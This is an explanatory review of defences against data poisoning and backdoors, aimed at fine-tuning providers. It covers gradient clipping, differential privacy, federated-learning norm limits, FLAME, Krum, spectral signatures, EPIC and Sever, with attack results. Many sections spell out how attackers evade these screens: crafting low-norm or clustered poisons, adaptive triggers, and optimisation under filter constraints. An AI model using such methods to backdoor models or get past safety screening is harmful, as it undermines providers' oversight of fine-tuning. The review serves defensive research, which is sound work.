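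Real gradients have shared tendencies of this size. He and colleagues found an average cosine of about −0.04 between random harmless examples and harmful ones. At that value, 950 benign examples would sum to −38 along u, and the attacker would need to poison at least 75 of the 1,000 examples to outweigh the benign ones. For harmless lists, they found a cosine of +0.05, at which 950 benign examples would add 47.5 along u, nearly twice as much as the poisons.

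Bach and colleagues note that cosines computed over billions of parameters are close to zero, so they used only the 1,000 parameters in each part of the model that safety training had changed most. Over these parameters, they compared gradients with the direction from the safety-trained model back to the original one. Harmless Dolly examples with moderate gradients had an average cosine of 0.244 with that direction in one set of attention weights in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but about zero in the middle layers. Treating gradients as random directions is therefore reasonable for some parts of a language model but not for others.

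The toy example also doesn't show that anyone can write text with a small gradient in a chosen direction. It is an argument against judging training examples by gradient size alone, but its poisons would stand out if a filter compared gradients with one another, because every pair of poisons has a cosine of 1, while pairs of benign examples have cosines of around 0.01.

### Poisons that survive clipping

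Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used this principle to build an attack in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They wanted to measure how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice, so they counted an attack as successful if they could tell from the trained model whether its training data had included the poisons.

For a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is its input x multiplied by a number that grows with the model's error. Ordinary backdoors rely on a large error. Doubling the error doubles the gradient and halves the number of poisons needed, but clipping removes that advantage. Jagielski and colleagues' attack, ClipBKD, instead uses an input along the direction in which ordinary data vary least. Benign gradients have almost no component in that direction, as in the toy example, so even a small poisoned gradient stands out.

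They summarise the requirement as "not only large gradients, but distinguishable gradients". ClipBKD still relies on large gradients, since it gives each poison the label that the model considers least likely, which makes the error large. It is evidence that an attack can work without the extra gradient length that clipping removes, but it doesn't show that the poisons would have passed a filter based on gradient size.

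ClipBKD did much better than an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of the picture. Jagielski and colleagues scored each attack by how reliably it let them distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, where 0 means not at all and 4.54 was the highest score 500 trials could establish. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary backdoor scored at most 0.11, even when they clipped gradients but added no noise. ClipBKD's scores were 3.84 times as high on average. ClipBKD also scored above zero on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, where the ordinary backdoor never did.

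Tighter clipping weakened ClipBKD when each training run began from different random weights. Without noise, its score on FashionMNIST fell from 0.79 at a clipping limit of 2 to 0.42 at 1 and 0.10 at 0.5. When every run began from the same weights, it scored the maximum of 4.54 at all three limits. A fine-tuning service is closer to the second case because each job starts from the same base model, although a newly added adapter may add some randomness. The experiment is otherwise very different from training a language model, since the networks had a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and learned to tell T-shirts from trousers.

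### Matching the direction of a gradient

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues designed an attack that does not depend on gradient length. The attacker wants a model to misclassify one particular picture, for example by labeling a certain otter as a dog. The attacker takes real pictures of dogs, keeps their correct labels, and changes their pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. This is harder to spot than adding the otter picture to the training data with the wrong label.

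The technique, gradient matching, starts by computing the gradient g_target that would teach a model the wrong answer for the otter. The attacker then adjusts the dog pictures to minimise

1 − cos(g_target, Σ g_poison)

where the sum runs over the altered pictures. The closer this comes to 0, the more closely training on the dogs imitates training on the mislabelled otter. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures altered, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match the length of the target gradient as well as its direction, success fell to 61.25%. Only in very narrow networks did matching the length help.

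An attacker can therefore succeed without aiming for a large gradient. But the formula doesn't require a small one, and Geiping and colleagues did not test whether the finished poisons would stay under a limit on gradient size. To produce poisons with small gradients deliberately, an attacker would need to add such a limit to the search, which might weaken the attack.

Clipping gradients and adding noise reduced the attack's success below 15% only when accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could also add similar noise and clipping while designing the poisons. Geiping and colleagues found that even a simple version of this worked well against the defense.

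This was mainly a test of noise, however, because Geiping and colleagues kept the clipping limit fixed at 1 while increasing the noise. To save computation, they also clipped the average gradient of each batch of training examples instead of the gradient of each example. The two kinds of clipping can have very different effects. Suppose a batch contains one poison with a gradient of length 50 and 99 benign examples with gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions. The benign gradients add up to a length of about 10, so the poison outweighs them five to one. Clipping the batch average preserves that ratio, while clipping each example's gradient to a length of 1 leaves the poison outweighed ten to one. *Witches' Brew* therefore doesn't show how well per-example clipping would have worked against its attack.

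### How many poisons can clipping and noise absorb?

Differential privacy comes with a guarantee against poisoning, but it weakens quickly as poisons are added. Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived it in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). Let J be a positive cost that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the model's error on the answer the attacker is trying to teach it. If the training method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy, then k poisons can reduce the expected cost to no less than

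e^(−kε) · J

With ε = 0.1, one poison can lower the cost by at most about 10%, but ten can lower it by up to 63% and 50 by more than 99%, so at 50 the guarantee is practically worthless. The guarantee also requires noise, because clipping alone provides no formal privacy, as Jagielski and colleagues note. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so the defence may withstand more poisons than the formula suggests.

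Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested this with backdoors in image classifiers. They added a small patch to some pictures from one class and gave them the label of another. DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when no more than 10% of the pictures in the class were altered. For CIFAR-10, that is 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set. In this case, DP-SGD could reduce attack success to 1% or less with 88.67% accuracy, compared with 91.24% for a model trained without it. The backdoor came back as the share of altered pictures rose.

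More noise in DP-SGD generally reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. The clipping limit had no consistent effect, and its influence changed with the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps). Razmi and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attack would struggle to choose a good limit. They think such differences in settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether DP-SGD stops backdoors.

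Their most effective defence trained 200 separate models on different parts of the data, had them vote on the label of each new example, and discarded examples on which too few agreed. It hardly depended on gradients and worked best with no noise. Training 200 copies of a large language model for each customer would be very expensive, though small adapters might reduce the cost.

### When the attacker writes the training code

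In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted a backdoor that worked on 99% of triggered pictures despite gradient shaping, which clips gradients and adds noise. The attacker secretly alters the code that computes the loss, and that code creates backdoored examples during training. The dataset itself is clean, so the result is not direct evidence that poisoned data can get past gradient shaping.

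Gradient shaping relies on poisoned examples being a small minority whose influence it can limit. But the altered code adds the backdoor to the loss for every batch, so every update helps teach the backdoor to the model. With the same clipping limit and noise, the defence did stop an ordinary attack that poisoned 1% of the data.

A customer who can only upload a file cannot alter the loss, so the result is more relevant to services such as Tinker, where customers control the loss function. It also suggests what might happen with an entirely harmful upload, since every batch would then push towards the harmful behaviour without any change to the code.

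### Tests on language models

The only experiments so far in this section that used a language model are the cosine measurements by He and Bach and their colleagues, and most of the models were tiny by current standards. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the closest test on a language model in *Amulet*, a software library for studying how defences against one risk affect others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, through a small adapter to label film reviews as positive or negative. To poison the data, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training examples and gave those examples the same label.

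The table gives attack success rates with ordinary training and with DP-SGD at two privacy levels. Each figure averages five runs.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Clipping and noise protected against 67 poisons far better than theory guarantees. At ε = 1, the guarantee for that many is e^(−67), which rules out nothing. But the protection had halved at a 1% poisoning rate and disappeared at 5%. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few poisons act as outliers, while thousands form a group whose gradients share a direction, which a limit on each example does not constrain. This matches the toy example, although they measured attack success, not gradients. Clipping and noise lowered accuracy by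 up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

The attacker in this test did not adapt to clipping, so the results are probably optimistic. The task was also much simpler than a typical fine-tuning job, because the model only had to choose between two labels. At high corruption fractions, a defence that deleted out-of-place words from the text, including the trigger, did better than clipping. It kept attack success between about 7% and 8% however many poisons there were, but it depends on the trigger being an odd word.

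Bach and colleagues report that clipping was also not enough to prevent language models from losing their refusals when fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless instructions. They conclude that the damage depends partly on which examples the model trains on, and not purely on the size of their gradients.

Clipping is therefore most useful to a provider when an honest customer has unknowingly downloaded a dataset containing a few poisons. It protects much less against a customer who fills a file with harmful examples. That file has no benign gradients to oppose the harmful ones, so clipping them all mainly slows training. Even this slowdown may disappear, because Adam-type optimisers, which developers commonly use for language models, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every gradient in the file has length 10 and the provider clips them all to 1, Adam will take almost exactly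 the same steps as before.

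## Update-size limits in federated learning

Researchers have tested size limits against well-informed attackers for longer in federated learning than in any other setting. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. Developers have used it to train phone keyboards to suggest the next word without collecting what people type. A server sends the current model to randomly selected participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts another round.

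Because the server never sees the data, a malicious client can train on anything, or skip training and write the update itself. The server averages the updates, so if 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each update counts for one thirtieth of the result. The best-known attack offsets this by multiplying the malicious update by 30, which can install the attacker's version of the model in a single round. This also makes the update 30 times as large, so limiting update size is an obvious defence.

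### Why a known threshold only clips

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, considered a server that ignores every update longer than a threshold M. They assumed that the attacker knows M and can therefore always stay within it. In that case, they argue, the rule is equivalent to clipping, where the server replaces each client's update Δ_k with

Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖ / M)

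DP-SGD does the same to the gradients of single examples. With M = 3, an attacker who knows the threshold can send an update of length 3, which passes either rule unchanged, so rejection offers no more protection than clipping against this attacker. Honest clients don't try to stay under the threshold, and when one sends an unusually large update, rejection discards it while clipping keeps a shortened version.

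A size limit does restrict how fast an attacker can move the model. If each round has m equally weighted clients, of which a are malicious, then in T rounds the attackers can shift the model by at most

T · a · M / m

With an update-size limit of M = 3, one attacker among 30 clients can shift the global model by 0.1 per round, which can add up to 20 over 200 rounds, much as the small aligned gradients added up in the earlier toy example. Whether the backdoor persists depends on how much of it the honest clients' updates undo.

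### Results by share of malicious clients

Sun's team tested this on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 chosen writers (about 300 images) as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, which made the attack harder than in earlier studies.

| Malicious clients | Attackers per round | Result |
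|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | One in every round | Attack succeeds without a defence and at M = 10 |
| 0.33% | One every ten rounds | Attack much weaker |

The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients and dropped when that share was below 1%. Targeting more writers also made the backdoor harder to plant. With one attacker in every round, limiting update size to 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary digits. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2, so few honest clients came near the limit. A limit of 5 stopped the attack only when the server also added a little random noise.

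This result favours size limits, even though the attacker knew the threshold. However, Sun and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may be possible within the limit, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded the next year in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). They tested five backdoors, choosing inputs so unusual that few or no honest clients would have them, so that honest training would do little to correct the model.

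| Task | Backdoor | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" | 200 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 7s from old Swedish church records labelled "1" | 3,383 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | People in traditional Cretan costume, given an unrelated label | 1,000 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled negative | 1,948 |
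| Next-word prediction (Reddit) | Sentences about Athens completed with a negative word | 80,000 |

All five backdoors worked when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, the range where Sun's team had found that attacks faded. The two results are compatible because the rarity of the input mattered as well as the size of the updates. When Wang's team gave honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs, the attack weakened on every task, though it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

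The team then tested the photograph, digit and tweet backdoors against five defences, with one attacker in every tenth round. The defences were norm clipping, added noise, RFA (which replaces the average with a kind of median), Krum (which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours) and Multi-Krum (which keeps several such updates). An attacker who controlled the training process and kept each update within a carefully chosen size got past all five.

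A weaker attacker, who could choose the training data but had to train normally, did less well. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this attacker on the photographs, and Krum also stopped it on the tweets. Clipping only slowed the backdoor, because the attacker could add a little more of it in each later round. This weaker attacker more closely resembles a fine-tuning customer, who also controls only the data.

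Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a backdoor may need only a small change to the model. Suppose that altering an input by at most ε is enough to fool the model. Under certain conditions, changing the weights of one layer by no more than

ε √n / ρ

can plant a backdoor on n inputs, where ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. A model that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs is therefore also easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights. The proof requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more examples than the layer has inputs. It supports the experiments without showing that every large model has such a weakness.

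### Strict defences and unusual clients

The defences that stopped the weaker attacker also excluded honest clients. Wang's team gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest pictures with the correct label, "airplane". Krum never selected their updates, and Multi-Krum did so only occasionally, when several of these clients were in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept rejecting that client's updates, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW's planes. Adding enough noise could also remove the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary pictures.

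*RoFL* (2021), which studies how to enforce size limits when the server cannot see individual updates, describes the same trade-off for norm bounds. A bound tight enough to stop attacks on rare inputs would also keep the model from learning less typical data. *RoFL* still concludes that norm bounds are worth having, because they block attacks that need only one round. Attacks on rare inputs must continue over many rounds and require a much stronger attacker, which the study considers a smaller concern in most real deployments.

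A fine-tuning provider would face this trade-off more often than the developer of a phone keyboard, because many of the provider's customers resemble the honest clients that Krum excluded.

### FLAME: direction, size and noise together

If a size limit alone is too weak, a server can combine it with other checks. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, proposed a defence with three steps:

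1. FLAME measures the cosine between every pair of updates and looks for one cluster containing more than half of them. It discards every update outside the cluster.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates in that round.
3. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit.

Updates from honest clients get smaller as training goes on, so a fixed size limit that suits the first rounds becomes too loose later. A limit based on the median update size tightens as the updates shrink. The median is also hard to manipulate as long as most clients are honest, just as a few harmful examples barely move the median of an uploaded fine-tuning dataset.

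On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of the rare-input attack from 42.8% to 4.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.0 percentage points. Against a version of the attack that kept its updates within a size limit, FLAME reduced the success rate from 56.1% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Against an older attack on next-word prediction, it reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

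Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker fully knew their defence, FLAME, and tried several ways of evading it on a dataset of network traffic. In the most informative test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and made their updates resemble the honest ones. The clustering step failed completely, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with that step alone. The full defence still reduced success to 0%, although only 5.7% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that making the malicious updates resemble honest ones weakened them enough for the noise to cancel them.

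That resilience depends on most clients being honest. When more than half were malicious, their updates made up most of the largest cluster, and FLAME discarded the honest clients' updates.

### Later tests

Independent results for FLAME are much worse. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks and defences on a common test bench, where 10% of clients are malicious and join rounds at random. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 near the end of a 300-round attack. A3FL and IBA are newer attacks that tune the trigger to the model.

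| Attack | No defence | Norm clipping | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 84.2% |
| Trigger split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 49.6% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 58.0% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As *RoFL* would predict, clipping cut the success rate of a single, greatly enlarged update from 99.4% to 0%, but it did not reduce the success of repeated attacks on rare inputs. On a handwriting dataset, those attacks succeeded 91.6% of the time without clipping and 93.8% with it.

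Four of the five attacks were more successful with FLAME than with no defence. FLAME caught between 7% and 36% of the malicious updates, but most of the updates it rejected were honest, which left the attackers with a larger share of the average. For every attack except the split trigger, under 5% of rejected updates were malicious. Rejecting updates at random would have done better, since at least 10% of updates were malicious in the rounds that Dao and colleagues counted.

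The figures for IBA overstate how badly these defences fail. Its triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has, and they fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. Limits on updates cannot prevent that part of the attack.

The newest comparison is in *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026). Four of the 100 clients were attackers, ten clients took part in each round, and the attack was not adapted to the defences. The table shows success rates when all four attackers used the same complete trigger. One of the defences, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data.

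| Defence | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 0.4% | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| FLAME | 0.1% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| FLTrust | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

Clipping with noise was the weakest defence on all three datasets, even though Lian and colleagues had set the noise low enough to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10. FLAME did much better here than in *BackFed*, perhaps because fewer attackers took part and each poisoned a smaller share of its data. Results on handwritten digits, which include the original evidence for norm limits, may be a poor guide to harder tasks.

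*SoK* mainly examines whether attackers gain by splitting a trigger among themselves. Most of the reported gain came from having more attackers. Going from one attacker to four or fourteen raised average success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. Attackers can still increase their numbers when the size of each update is limited, because the limit does not restrict how many updates they send.

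None of these later figures involves an attacker who adapted to a size limit. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested such an attacker and found that a single malicious client could defeat norm bounding unless the threshold was so small that accuracy fell sharply. In 2019, Sun's team had found that a limit of 3 was enough, but warned that better attacks might exist.

### What changes when the attacker uploads a file

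A fine-tuning customer has less control over the gradient than a federated client has over its update. A client can scale its update to a length of exactly 2.9, but a customer has to find text that both produces a gradient of that length on the provider's model and teaches the model the harmful behaviour. Rejection and clipping are equivalent for a customer only to the extent that such text exists. Wang's experiments suggest that having less control hinders attackers mostly against defences that compare updates with one another. The attacker who could only choose data failed against Krum, which makes such comparisons, but still got past clipping.

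The provider also has more information than a federated server. It can read every example and compute each one's gradient separately, while the server receives one update summarising everything a client did. Some federated systems encrypt the individual updates and reveal only their total. Federated clients receive the current model in every round, so an attacker can check an update against a known limit before sending it, whereas a customer of a closed model cannot measure the model's gradients directly. The provider can also test the finished model, which gives it a second chance to catch an attack.

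Other differences favour the fine-tuning attacker. A federated attacker is usually one of many clients, while a fine-tuning customer supplies the entire dataset. If one client in 30 is malicious, a limit of M lets it move the average by up to M/30. If every example in a customer's batch is harmful and the gradients point the same way, the same limit lets the batch move the average by up to M, 30 times as far. The customer does not need hundreds of rounds to make up for dilution by other clients, and can often choose how many times training repeats the file.

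The lack of honest participants also undermines several defences. FLAME's clustering step and median limit assume an honest majority, as does Krum's preference for updates with close neighbours, so none of them would help with a wholly harmful upload. FLTrust avoids the problem by using the server's own data as its baseline. It held the attack on CIFAR-10 to 20.6% but admitted 63.5% of the malicious updates.

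The backdoors on rare inputs lasted because few honest clients had examples that contradicted them. Dangerous requests are similarly rare in ordinary business data, so a customer's harmless examples would seldom teach the model to refuse such requests. The provider itself would have to add refusals to the training data, as Guan's team did.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), several parties jointly fine-tuned a language model, some of them on unsafe data. The model became significantly less safe, and the server could hardly tell the malicious clients from the honest ones by comparing their models. The attackers had changed only their data, as a fine-tuning customer would. The paper proposes that the server leave the updates alone and repair the model afterwards with further safety training, which Huang's team thought too expensive to repeat for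 every customer.

A detector that relies on the provider's own reference data can fail if an attacker obtains that data. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) tested this on a detector that needs only ten clean images on the server. Attackers who knew the method but not the server's exact reference succeeded at most 0.37% of the time, whether they adapted the size of their updates, the direction or both. Attackers who had the exact reference succeeded 0.73% of the time when they adapted only the direction, and 94.91% of the time when they adapted both size and direction.

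## Outlier removal: the attacks that broke it and the theorem that limits damage

Krum and FLAME discard updates that lie far from the others. Data sanitization applies the same idea to training examples by removing those that look unusual before training. Defenders reason that a poisoned example resembling ordinary data could hardly change what the model learns, so an effective one has to stand out. Many gradient screens rely on a version of this argument, with gradients in place of the raw data.

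### Evasion as an optimization problem

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the argument from the attacker's side. The attacker knows the training procedure, the clean training data and the test data, and may add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The paper considered five filters. Each scores every example and removes the highest-scoring ones in each class, for instance the top 5%.

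| Filter | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular values | Those with a large part outside the data's main directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

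An attacker who knows the filter can write it into the problem as a constraint. The attacker maximises the test error of the model that results from training on the filtered data, subject to

score(x, y) < τ for every poisoned example (x, y)

where τ is the filter's threshold. Any solution passes the filter by construction, so what remains to find out is how much harm the attacker can do within the limit. On the Enron collection of emails, test error in spam detection rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, the error in telling positive from negative rose from 12% to 29%.

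Koh and colleagues also tried several older poisoning attacks, and none got past the filters. A defender who tested only those would have concluded that the filters worked.

The experiments used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models, and gave the attacker more information than most real attackers have. The attacks on text also produced word counts instead of readable sentences, while a fine-tuning customer has to upload actual text. A person might have noticed something odd about the word counts.

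### Why clustered poisons look normal

The nearest-neighbour filter fails because each score depends on only a few points. If an attacker places ten identical examples far from all the honest data, each has nine neighbours at distance zero. Its score, the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, is therefore zero, the lowest possible. A single example in the same place would have scored very high.

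A filter based on singular values can fail for a related reason. It finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and treats anything outside them as suspicious. Suppose 970 honest examples have components of about 1 along some minor direction, and 30 poisoned examples have components of 10. The squared components add up to about 970 for the honest examples and 3,000 for the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples therefore roughly quadruple the variation along that direction, so the filter may count it as one of the main directions and stop treating large components along it as suspicious.

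Koh and colleagues evaded the loss filter by first choosing a bad model that still fits its training data well, then finding poisons that lead training towards it. The poisons have low loss because that model fits them. Regularization, which like clipping limits how far any single example can move the model, sometimes made the attacks more damaging. The researchers conclude that anomaly detectors work well on anomalies that arise independently, such as random noise, but that a defence against poisoning has to account for examples an attacker has placed together.

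### Spectral signatures

Poisons that share a direction increase the variation along it, and a defender can use that increase to find them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did this for backdoored pictures. Their method first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it takes the vector r_i that a late layer of the network computes for each picture, subtracts the average r̄, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. The score of picture i is

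τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned pictures. GradSentry also uses singular values, but it computes them within each example's gradient instead of across examples.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction, and poisons make up a fraction ε of the label's examples, a sufficient condition is

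(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The averages must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 24σ apart at ε = 1%, so the proof covers rarer poisons only if they are more distinctive.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 for one label made a network misclassify more than 90% of images with the trigger. After the method removed the suspected images, the misclassification rate came within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Vector length alone would not have identified the poisoned images, because the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially. The method also failed on raw pixels. Clean and poisoned images separate only once a network has learned to use the trigger, so a provider would have to train on an upload, screen it and train again.

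The network amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced adaptive attacks designed to weaken that link. The attacks leave the correct labels on some pictures with the trigger, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone, and they vary the trigger from picture to picture. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons, averaged over three runs. The last two rows are the adaptive attacks.

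| Attack | Success, no filter | Poisons removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| Different trigger for each picture | 95.3% | 63.5% | 1.1% |
| Trigger tied to one class of pictures | 96.5% | 62.9% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive, blended image | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% |

Three other filters that rely on the same separation also failed against the adaptive attacks. SPECTRE, the best of them, removed at least 96% of the poisons in all six ordinary attacks but only 6.9% and 0% in the adaptive ones. Even without a filter, the disguise lowered the blended attack's success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. The disguise also became much less effective as the number of poisons approached 1,000.

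In both the second and third rows of the table, the filter removed about 63% of the poisons and left about 55. One attack collapsed and the other was unaffected, so recall alone doesn't show whether a filter stopped an attack. That depends on whether the remaining poisons are enough to teach the model the backdoor.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested spectral signatures on tables of data, such as loan records. It was the most effective defence they tried, but it mostly failed to separate the poisoned examples once they chose trigger values that were common in the target class. On one dataset the poisoned examples still formed a visible separate group, but a clean class showed a similar pattern, so a defender could not have told which to remove. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that finding backdoored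 examples without any assumptions is an ill-defined task. Every filter needs some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Removing examples with isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) applied outlier removal to gradients. The paper studied attacks such as Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, which imitates training on a mislabelled target. Of 500 such poisons in a network trained from scratch, only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success. During training, their gradients moved towards the target's gradient and away from those of the rest of their class. They also moved away from one another, because each poison had started from a different picture.

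Their defence, EPIC, removes training examples with isolated gradients. Every few passes over the data, it picks a set of representative examples from each class, assigns every example to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other examples assigned to it. In the tests below, the attacker had altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Attack and type of training | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
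|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor), from scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

These results are strong, and EPIC did not reduce accuracy in the two tests that started from a trained network, as a fine-tuning provider does. EPIC also outperformed filters that drop the highest-loss examples. Those filters mostly removed clean pictures.

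Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the defence, but they did not test one. They argue that such an attacker would need to create clusters of effective poisons, and that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. They leave one possible approach, choosing the starting pictures more carefully, to future work.

Clustering also defeated the nearest-neighbour filter. Koh's attackers could place their examples almost anywhere, whereas attackers facing EPIC could change each picture only slightly, which is partly why their poisons became isolated. A fine-tuning customer can write the text freely, so EPIC's results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

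### Sever

A cluster of poisons can pass a filter for isolated examples, but to change the model it still has to pull the parameters in some direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, built a filter around that pull. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient g_i at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
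3. Find the direction v in which the centred gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
5. If the scores are small in total, stop. Otherwise choose a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1 with the rest.

The random threshold makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. The filter always removes the highest-scoring example, and it removes an example with a tenth of that score 10% of the time. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the examples, highest scores first, in each of a set number of rounds.

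Sever can catch low-norm poisons that a size-based screen would miss. In the earlier toy example, 50 poisoned gradients of length 0.5 point along u, among 950 benign ones of length 1 in random directions. Training ends where the average gradient is close to zero, so assume the benign gradients offset the poisons, with an average component of −0.026 along u. The squared components along u then sum to about 13, almost all from the poisons, compared with at most about 1.7 in any other direction. Sever would therefore choose a direction very close to u and give each poison a score of about 0.25, some 300 times that of a typical benign example.

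### The theorem

The theorem begins with honest examples from some true distribution. An attacker may inspect them all and replace any fraction ε of them with anything at all. Two conditions must hold for the honest examples, at every setting of the parameters:

- The variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
- Their average gradient is within σ√ε of the true average, the one that unlimited honest data would give.

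If the losses also have a lower limit, then with probability at least 9/10 Sever returns parameters at which no small step can reduce the true average loss at a rate faster than

γ + O(σ√ε)

Here γ is the tolerance of the training procedure, and O omits a constant factor. At a perfect solution, the rate would be zero. Raising ε from 1% to 4% doubles σ√ε, from 0.1σ to 0.2σ. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, whereas the error of most simple methods grows with it.

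The theorem covers every attacker who meets its conditions, including one who knows exactly how Sever works. It limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that Sever finds the poisoned examples. The proof shows that each round removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as honest ones, so up to half of the removed examples could be honest. Sever stops when the remaining examples can no longer shift the average gradient much, even if some of them are poisoned.

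The proof also works only if no more than about 3% of the data is corrupted, because it needs at least two thirds of the data to remain and allows the filter to remove up to 11 times the number of corrupted examples. A tighter proof might raise this limit, but not beyond 50%.

### How Sever performed

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails against 96 settings of Koh and colleagues' attack. With 1% poisoned data, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%. The other methods, including a filter that removed the examples with the largest gradients, had worst errors ranging from 13.43% to 20.48%. Without poisoned data, the error was 3%.

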